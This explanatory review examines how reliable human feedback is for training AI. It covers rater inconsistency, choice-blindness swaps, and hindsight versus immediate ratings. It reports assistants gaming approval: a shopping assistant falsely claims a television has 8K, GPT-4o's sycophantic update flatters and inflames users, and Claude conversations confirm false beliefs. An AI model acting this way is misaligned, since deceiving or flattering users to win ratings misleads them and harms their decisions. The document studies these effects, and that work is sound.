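Suppose a rater scores five prompts on a harmful theme 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100, and five harmless prompts 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40. The variance is 200 within the theme and 1,100 overall, so the ratio is 0.18. A stricter rater scores each prompt 30 points higher, up to the maximum of 100. Her harmful-theme scores are 90, 100, 100, 100 and 100. The variance falls to 16 within the theme and 684 overall, and the ratio drops to 0.02. She looks far more consistent only because she is harsher. This effect could produce part of the reported correlation of −0.65 between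 inconsistency and average harm scores.

It is also unclear how much rater inconsistency affects the scores. The researchers compared the more consistent half of the raters with the less consistent half and found average scores 13.2 points apart. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only half that, about 6.6 points.

To get majority verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the five scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped it on 11. The researchers don't explain how they got 18.6 percent from these counts, but the two add up to 28 prompts, which is about 18.6 percent of 150. If they calculated it that way, removing the less consistent raters flipped only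 about 11 percent of verdicts. They also don't report a comparison with a random half of the raters, which would flip some close verdicts too.

### Scoring answers and choosing between them

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) changed the form of the question instead of its wording. They took 720 pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and recruited 33 annotators through a graduate computer science course. Each annotator scored individual replies from 1 to 5 and, on another occasion, chose between the two replies in each pair or marked no preference. The researchers converted each pair's scores into a choice, counting equal scores as no preference.

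| Choices compared | Same choice | Opposite choices | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, both scoring separately | 54% | 14% | 0.38 |
| Two people, both choosing directly | 59% | 19% | 0.40 |
| One person, scoring and then choosing or the reverse | 60% | 12% | 0.50 |

Raters agreed with each other about equally often in both formats. But the same person chose the same answer in both formats only 60 percent of the time, hardly more often than two people chose the same answer in one format. Only about a quarter of the items that caused strong disagreement in one format also did so in the other.

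People changed their minds less often than the 60 percent figure suggests. They picked opposite winners in only 12 percent of cases. In another 28 percent, they expressed a preference in one format and none in the other. A five-point scale makes this likely, because someone can give two replies a 4 and still like one slightly better. The human experiment also didn't repeat questions in the same format, so some of the mismatch may be ordinary inconsistency that would appear even if the question stayed the same.

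A repeat in the same format would help explain disagreement between different people, which agreement rates among the summary raters left unresolved. The earlier formula for two groups of raters also works for two people who choose the left answer in a pair with probabilities x and y. If each choice is independent, the average rate at which they repeat their own choices exceeds the rate at which they agree with each other by

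(x − y)².

Suppose raters agree with each other 73 percent of the time. If they repeat their own choices only 76 percent of the time when asked again, most of their disagreement comes from each rater's own inconsistency. If they repeat their choices 95 percent of the time, most of it comes from steady differences of opinion.

Memory can distort this calculation, since a rater who remembers an earlier answer may repeat it. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend placing at least 20 other items between repeats, preferably with the repeat in a different session. They also recommend 15 to 20 repeated items per rater, which is enough to estimate average consistency across many raters but not to judge an individual. For a rater who would repeat 80 percent of their choices in the long run, an estimate from 20 items has a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

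### Choices that someone else swapped

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people notice when a choice attributed to them isn't theirs. The experiment adapts a method in which psychologists ask people to choose between two photographs of faces, then hand them the one they rejected and ask why they chose it. Wu had 50 online workers each compare 20 pairs of chatbot replies. After four of the choices, the next page showed the rejected reply under a heading that called it the participant's choice, and asked them to justify it.

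Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9 percent), and 39 of the 50 participants objected to none. One person, choosing between explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star, first picked one that mentioned the planet Venus. After the swap, the same person praised the "specific and accurate information" in a reply that called Lucifer a planet.

However, many justifications still matched the original choice.

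| What the justification matched | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit objection to the swap | 18 | 9% |
| The reply the person had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| The reply that replaced it | 42 | 21% |
| Neither, such as "Good response. I like it" | 71 | 35.5% |

Language models made the initial classifications, and all of them were then checked by hand. Nine participants who had not objected during the task described the swapping in a questionnaire afterwards, so some participants may have noticed it without objecting at the time.

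The experiment shows that people's stated reasons are poor evidence of why they chose an answer. It is weaker evidence about whether they had a preference, because Wu never asked them to choose again. Someone can prefer one of two unfamiliar texts and, a moment later, not recognise which one they preferred, especially if only one is on the screen. The swaps came after participants had submitted their choices, so failing to notice a swap would not by itself put a wrong label into training data.

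Wu therefore tested wrong labels separately, by randomly flipping a share of the labels in Anthropic's data and training small reward models on the result. With 10 percent of labels flipped, the smaller model's accuracy on the original labels fell by only 0.9 points, and with 30 percent flipped it fell by 4.5 points. But the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers shrank much faster, halving at about 16 percent flipped labels for the smaller model and 33 percent for the larger one.

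The formula that turns scores into choices predicts this pattern. Flipping a fifth of the labels reduces a preference from 73 to 64 percent and the score lead from one point to about 0.57, but the same answer stays ahead. So a smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean a worse ranking.

Where the wrong labels fall matters more. When Wu flipped the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the signal almost disappeared, while flipping the 30 percent with the largest gaps left it largely intact. Real raters probably also reverse themselves mostly on close decisions. But a rater who answers those at random will reverse only about half of them, whereas Wu flipped them all, so this test is harsher than ordinary inconsistency.

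### What people say they want and what they reward

A settled preference should also show up in more than one kind of behaviour. Before their conversations, 1,396 PRISM participants rated the importance of seven qualities, including factual accuracy, safety and creativity. Chen and colleagues compared these ratings with the scores the participants later gave to 29,347 answers.

How well participants' scores matched these priorities depended on how the researchers measured the qualities. When they used features of the text, such as the number of cautionary phrases as a sign of safety, they found almost no match. People who gave a quality one standard deviation more priority rewarded its textual sign by only 0.08 points more on average. When the researchers instead used other participants' opinions of which models were strong on each quality, the figure rose to 0.93 points and was clearly above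 zero. Researchers who used only the text features could have concluded that people don't know what they want. Some of the difference may arise because opinions averaged over many people are steadier than a count of phrases.

Participants also gave higher scores to longer answers, although the survey had not asked about length. Among answers to the same prompt, those one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher, and length was more strongly associated with scores than any other feature was. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight later, so a specific complaint predicted behaviour even though the general priorities had not.

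In the same study, Chen and colleagues randomly split each person's conversations into two halves and estimated from each half how much that person rewarded various features. The two sets of estimates were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.02. Yet when the researchers fitted a statistical model to data from all the participants, they found clear and lasting differences between people, especially in how much they valued length. To see whether both results could be true, they simulated people with stable preferences of the estimated size. Even for length, the correlation between halves was only 0.04, because most participants had about six conversations. A short record of apparently inconsistent ratings is therefore weak evidence that a person has no settled preference.

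### Whether reflection reveals a judgement or creates one

These results fit two views of what happens when a rater thinks longer. On one view, the rater already has a judgement, quick ratings measure it badly because of haste, misreading or a poor question, and reflection removes these errors. The lasting differences in how people value length support this view, as do the many justifications in Wu's experiment that still matched the original choice.

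On the other view, a person has no judgement until someone asks, and then forms one by reflecting on the arguments and wording at hand. Ghafouri and colleagues lean towards this view for many questions of value, and describe alignment as aiming at a target that is partly formed by asking about it. The reactor requests give this view some support, as do earlier experiments cited by Wu, in which people who were handed a photo of the face they had not chosen carried the false preference into later choices.

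Researchers could compare the two views by asking people for quick ratings, giving them time and information to reflect, and then asking again. None of the studies above did all of this.

| Design | Expected if reflection reveals a judgement | Expected if reflection creates one |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the quick question several times before reflection | A person's usual quick answer predicts the considered verdict | Quick answers predict it poorly |
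| Randomly vary the wording and the order of arguments during reflection | Different versions lead to the same verdict | The verdict depends on the version |
| Ask again weeks later in fresh words, without reminders or news of how things turned out | The verdict returns when the person reflects afresh | The verdict fades, or lasts mainly because the person remembers it |

No single row is decisive. Even if raters already hold a settled judgement, their quick answers may predict their considered verdict poorly, because haste biases everyone in the same direction. A judgement created during reflection may also last for years once a person has adopted it. A control group that answered the same questions at the same times, but without the period of reflection, would show how much people's answers change anyway.

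The second row matters most for using considered judgements as a target, because a judgement can be new and still be sound. The man with the damp wall had no opinion about his gutter before he saw the crack. The same facts would probably have led him to the same verdict whether he read about damp before or after talking to his neighbour. Order may matter more when judging whether a letter of condolence strikes the right tone. If equally careful people approve of the letter or reject it depending on which arguments they hear first, there is no single reflective verdict to measure. A developer could then report how the verdict varies, or choose a procedure openly and defend it as fair.

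### Consistent and wrong

A rater can be consistent and still often be wrong. Suppose one rater always picks the longer of two answers, and the longer one is better in 60 percent of pairs. This rater will repeat every choice and be wrong 40 percent of the time. Suppose a second rater reads each pair afresh and picks the better answer 85 percent of the time, with errors that are independent between readings. This rater will repeat only 0.85² + 0.15², or about 75 percent, of their choices.

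A developer who chose between these two raters by consistency would keep the worse one. Shortening the better answers without removing anything useful would expose the first rater's preference for length, and so would checking the rater against gold answers. Rewording the question wouldn't, because it doesn't change which answer is longer.

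## Approval in the moment and judgement after the consequences

Asking people the same question twice tests how consistent their ratings are, but gives them no new information. People who follow a chatbot's advice and see the results are better informed when they give a second rating. This hindsight rating can differ sharply from the one they gave at the end of the conversation.

### Why early ratings reward high expectations

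Someone who asks a shopping assistant for help wants a product that suits them. A rating at the end of the conversation can only reflect whether they expect the product to suit them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that fine-tuning on such ratings teaches an assistant to raise expectations, because that is often easier than giving good advice.

In one of their examples, a simulated customer needs a television with 8K resolution and wants the cheapest one that has it. Only the assistant can see the full product details. Televisions A and C both have 8K and cost $1,860 and $1,438, respectively. Television B costs $1,010, but its resolution isn't listed. An assistant fine-tuned on immediate ratings claimed that B had 8K and recommended it, so the customer bought it. An assistant fine-tuned on hindsight ratings recommended C.

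A little arithmetic shows why the false claim pays. Suppose a suitable television is worth 1 to the customer and an unsuitable one −1. If the customer thinks B has 8K with probability q, buying it looks worth

q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1.

An assistant that admits the resolution isn't listed might leave q at 0.5, giving B an apparent value of 0. Claiming that B has 8K might raise q to 0.95 and B's apparent value to 0.9. The customer then leaves happier and gives a higher rating, even though the television is the same. Once the television arrives, its value is 1 or −1 whatever the assistant said, so the false claim no longer raises the rating.

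Liang and colleagues call the first quantity the foresight value. It depends on what the user believes after the conversation, which the assistant can influence. The hindsight value depends on a separate prediction of what will happen, made without reading the conversation.

### Simulating the outcome

Real outcomes can take months to arrive, and letting people follow bad advice in order to collect ratings could harm them. Liang and colleagues simulated the outcomes instead. They also simulated the customers, using a larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, so no human ratings went into the training. Each training example had four steps:

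1. The simulated customer talked to the assistants of two stores about a product it needed.
2. It bought one of three products or left without buying.
3. A world model, meaning a model that predicts what happens next, revealed whether the purchase met the customer's requirement.
4. The customer chose the store that had served it better, which produced a preference pair.

For comparison, the researchers trained other assistants on choices made without the third step. They collected 10,000 training pairs each for shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses.

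They measured success by what they call true utility. A customer who buys nothing scores 0, and one who buys an unsuitable product scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so television C scores 1 and television A scores 1,438/1,860, or 0.77.

With immediate ratings, the small model Llama 2 7B reached an average satisfaction score of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its customers' average utility was −0.71. No purchase can have a utility below −1, so at least 71 percent of those customers must have bought something unsuitable. With hindsight ratings, average utility was 0.18.

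### What people thought before and after

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama 3 8B, one trained on immediate ratings and the other on hindsight ratings. They randomly assigned 100 people to each version, spread over ten shopping scenarios. Participants received a requirement and could ask the assistant about the feature and the price, and it gave answers the researchers had generated in advance. Participants bought a product or left, then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers next learned whether the product met the requirement. All participants then gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, which the researchers used to measure regret.

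| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants' first ratings differ by 0.05 points (standard error about 0.14), so a developer with only those ratings would have no reason to prefer either assistant. Their second ratings differ by 1.06 points (standard error about 0.19).

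Immediate ratings of the hindsight-trained assistant also correlated positively with true utility, but the researchers found no significant correlation for the other assistant. How well an immediate rating predicts the outcome therefore seems to depend on how truthful the assistant is.

The human study compared two fine-tuned models with each other, but not with the original. It shows that the kind of feedback matters, but the evidence that immediate feedback made the model worse than it was before fine-tuning comes from the simulations, in which true utility fell during training. Participants in the human study also had nothing at stake, since the researchers assigned their requirement, they spent no money, and the session took about five minutes.

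### What a simulated outcome leaves out

A world model's mistakes are less dangerous than a customer's false hopes, because the assistant can create false hopes by what it says but can't cause the world model's mistakes that way. When Liang and colleagues replaced the large world model with the assistant's own small one, average utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from immediate ratings.

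Shopping is an easy case, though, because a product table shows whether a television has 8K. No such table exists for whether a couple should separate or a patient should change medicines. A world model trained on similar text to the assistant may also have the same errors. If both wrongly treat a food supplement as a cure for insomnia, the world model will simulate a user who sleeps well and approves of the advice.

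Replacing the real customer with a simulated one may also lose information. Liang and colleagues checked their simulated customer against 30 people in each of ten scenarios, and it chose the same store as the majority every time. This is encouraging, but it is compatible with a true match rate as low as 74 percent. Comparing against the majority also hides individual differences, and two people may feel quite differently about the same result.

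The researchers decide what the simulation reveals. In one failure, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Models at $950 and $770 both had them, but the hindsight-trained assistant claimed that only the $950 model did. The customer bought it, overpaid by $180, and had no way to find out. A check of the racks would have found nothing wrong, and this form of hindsight covered the purchase but not the alternatives.

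A simulation also has to stop somewhere. Liang and colleagues prove that the error from stopping early shrinks exponentially as the simulation gets longer, provided that later results count for less than earlier ones. If each month counts 90 percent as much as the month before, a ten-month simulation leaves out 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent, of the total weight, and a thirty-month simulation leaves out 4 percent. Advice that does most of its harm in the third year would look good in the ten-month simulation.

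### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because of favourable quick ratings and despite a warning from careful judges. The update made the model noticeably sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

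The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, though it called this an early assessment.

Before the release, OpenAI's automatic evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, which give a new version to a small number of users and compare their reactions with other users', people seemed to like the update. Some experienced staff who had spent time talking to the model said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were mostly worried about its tone and style and didn't name sycophancy as the problem.

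OpenAI considered holding the update back solely on the testers' judgement, but launched it because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong. Its process favoured the users' ratings because they were numerical, while the testers could offer only an impression. OpenAI also had no firm rule that a fault in a model's behaviour could stop a release, as a serious safety risk could. The programmer Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the evaluations and A/B tests over the testers.

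The A/B tests were also a poor check on this update because they measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the update had trained the model partly on the same kind of ratings. A model that has learned to get thumbs-up ratings will do well in a test that counts them, whether or not its advice has improved.

OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday 27 April and the next day began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In its second, it said that it would change its release process by adding tests for sycophancy, letting some users try models early, and blocking a launch over behaviour problems even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B tests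 look good.

The testers' verdict was only partly a considered judgement. They had experience and time, but they hadn't worked out what was wrong. OpenAI has not said how many testers had doubts, or how often testers had felt the same about updates that caused no trouble. If they had doubts about most updates, acting on those doubts would have stopped many good updates. A developer can find out how reliable such doubts are by recording each one before release and checking later which proved right.

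### Ratings of conversations that may have done harm

In a larger study, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked at how people rate conversations that might lead them astray. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for ones that could cause people to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. They call this disempowerment. The two lead authors work at Anthropic.

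A transcript rarely shows what a person's values are or what they did next, so the researchers mainly measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation will lead to disempowerment. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential for each kind of distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For distorted beliefs, leaving a minor factual error uncorrected counted as mild, endorsing a questionable belief as moderate, and confirming a delusion as severe. Where the potential was moderate or severe, Opus also checked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret.

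More than 95 percent of Opus's ratings fell within one level of a human's. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a program that always answered "mild" would fail only on the severe cases. Sharma and colleagues warn against reading their figures as precise estimates.

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048 percent, and signs that a user had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018 percent. The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to tell it. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8 percent, and was below 1 percent in those about software development.

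The ratings come from a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 in which users had clicked thumbs up or down. Sharma and colleagues compared the share of thumbs-up ratings with the average for all rated conversations.

| Kind of distortion | Thumbs-up rate where the potential was moderate or severe | Thumbs-up rate where there were signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|
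| Beliefs about reality | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | Above average | Well below average |

People thus tended to like the conversations that put them at risk. Those who then acted against their own values, for example by sending an ex-partner a message Claude had written, rated the conversation badly. "It wasn't me" was a typical comment. Most of those who had adopted a false belief kept believing it, in some cases after losing money or ending a relationship over it.

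The last column needs care because the signs of harm are partly signs of approval or disapproval. Regret was one of the main signs of a distorted action, and someone who has just written that they regret following the advice will probably click thumbs down. Thanking Claude for opening one's eyes counted as a sign of a distorted belief, and someone who writes that will probably click thumbs up. The column also can't show how often people regret acting on such advice, because it leaves out those who acted and said nothing.

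Users also chose whether to rate, and each rating covers a whole conversation. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every subject area, so differences between subjects, such as relationship advice and programming, don't fully explain the higher ratings.

Training on these thumbs ratings could therefore make a model worse in this respect, but a developer's own reward model does not necessarily share the users' bias. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used one of Anthropic's reward models to select the best. Selecting from more replies did not much change how often the selected reply was disempowering. The reward model therefore gave little protection, even though it had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

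### Experiments on flattery

Users who rate real conversations differ in many ways, so isolating the effect of flattery requires an experiment. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They then read an AI reply that either took the writer's side or agreed with the forum. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight exchanges with GPT-4o, which was instructed to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified.

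The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after a flattering reply than after a critical one, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the model again | +0.83 | +0.61 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |

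People gave higher marks to the replies that left them less willing to apologise or make amends. They described the flattering model as objective and fair about as often as the critical one, so they evidently didn't notice the flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) have since published the work in *Science* under the same title, with three experiments and 2,405 participants.

One version of the model took the person's side and the other condemned them. There was no neutral version, so the figures don't separate the effect of flattery on people's views from the effect of criticism. In the second experiment, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some people who felt more in the right may have been right to. The researchers measured intentions a few minutes after the conversation and didn't find out whether anyone apologised.

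*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants, one of which followed a representative sample of Americans for three weeks. By the end, people who talked to a sycophantic AI were nearly as likely to take personal problems to it as to close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real social lives. Yet when people could choose among several styles of reply, most chose the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because they thought its advice was better.

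A hindsight rating might miss this kind of harm altogether. People who find their friends more tiresome than they did three weeks ago have no reason to blame a chatbot, and may rate it more highly because it compares well with those friends. The researchers could detect the change only by comparing groups of people who had talked to different models.

### Whether hindsight is fair

Hindsight has its own biases, including outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out rather than by what anyone could have known at the time. The plumber proved the gutter theory wrong by opening the damp wall, but blaming the gutter was sensible when the only visible fault was a crack above the patch.

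Luck mostly adds noise to judgements made after the consequences. Suppose one assistant recommends a route that gets travellers to the airport on time on 80 percent of journeys, and another recommends a route that does so on 60 percent. If one traveller follows each, only the one on the better route will be on time in 32 percent of such pairs (0.8 × 0.4), and only the one on the worse route in 12 percent (0.6 × 0.2). In the other 56 percent, both will be on time or both will be late. Someone judging by one pair will often be misled or left undecided, but after a few hundred journeys it will be clear which route is better.

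Rare disasters are harder to deal with. If advice to skip travel insurance saves 99 people in 100 a little money and ruins the other, there is a 61 percent chance that none of 50 people who follow it will be ruined. All 50 would then recommend it. Simulated outcomes help here because an evaluator can look at a thousand possible journeys instead of the one that a real traveller experiences.

People may also defend what they have already chosen, which would make their later ratings too kind. A similar tendency may explain why so many Claude users held on to false beliefs after losing money or relationships because of them, although the simplest explanation is that they still thought the beliefs were true. In the shopping study, ratings of the less truthful assistant fell by more than a point, so participants can't have defended their purchases very strongly, but they had little reason to because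 the money wasn't theirs.

That study also mostly avoids the problem of luck. Whether a television has 8K is settled before anyone buys it, so a participant who had read the specification in advance could have given the same verdict without waiting. The result supports giving raters the missing facts, but it provides little evidence about how well people judge advice whose results depend on chance.

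Researchers could measure these biases by showing the same conversations to three groups of people who had no part in them. The first group would see only the conversation, and the second would also see every relevant fact that someone could have found out at the time. The third would see all of this and the outcome. Comparing the first two groups would show how better information changes people's judgements. If the third group judged the same advice more harshly after a bad outcome than after a good one, the gap would be outcome bias. The second group's judgements are probably the best guide to whether people would endorse the advice on reflection. The third group is more useful for discovering facts that nobody knew to look for.

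### When the two judgements diverge

In the cases above, immediate approval and later judgement came apart under four conditions, which can overlap.

| Condition | What goes wrong in the first rating | What can correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden errors | The user can't check a false or missing fact | A specification, a test or an expert |
| Flattery | The user enjoys being told they are right and counts this as quality | Someone with no stake in the matter |
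| Delayed costs | The harm comes later or builds up slowly | A follow-up, with a control group if the cause is hard to see |
| Persuasive presentation | Confidence and fluency take the place of evidence | An opposing argument or an independent check |

Waiting helps most with hidden errors that become apparent later, as when a customer plugs in the television. It helps less with flattery, because someone who never hears the other side of a quarrel may stay convinced they were right for years. With persuasive presentation, it helps more than with flattery but less than with hidden errors. The evaluators who accepted wrong answers under a time limit would probably have caught many of the wrong programs when they used them, but a false account of a story can go unchallenged until someone reads the story.

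The two judgements usually agree when people can check an answer as they read it and don't want a particular verdict. A cook who asks how to rescue a salty soup knows within minutes whether the advice worked. The judgements can also agree when people can't check the answer but the assistant is truthful. Average satisfaction with the hindsight-trained shopping assistant barely changed after participants learned the outcome, from 3.69 to 3.71.

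Disapproval may be more reliable than approval. OpenAI found that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and an answer that is irrelevant, broken or rude will rarely look better later. Personal advice is an exception. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments gave lower ratings to replies that told them they had behaved badly, and some participants may have needed to hear that.
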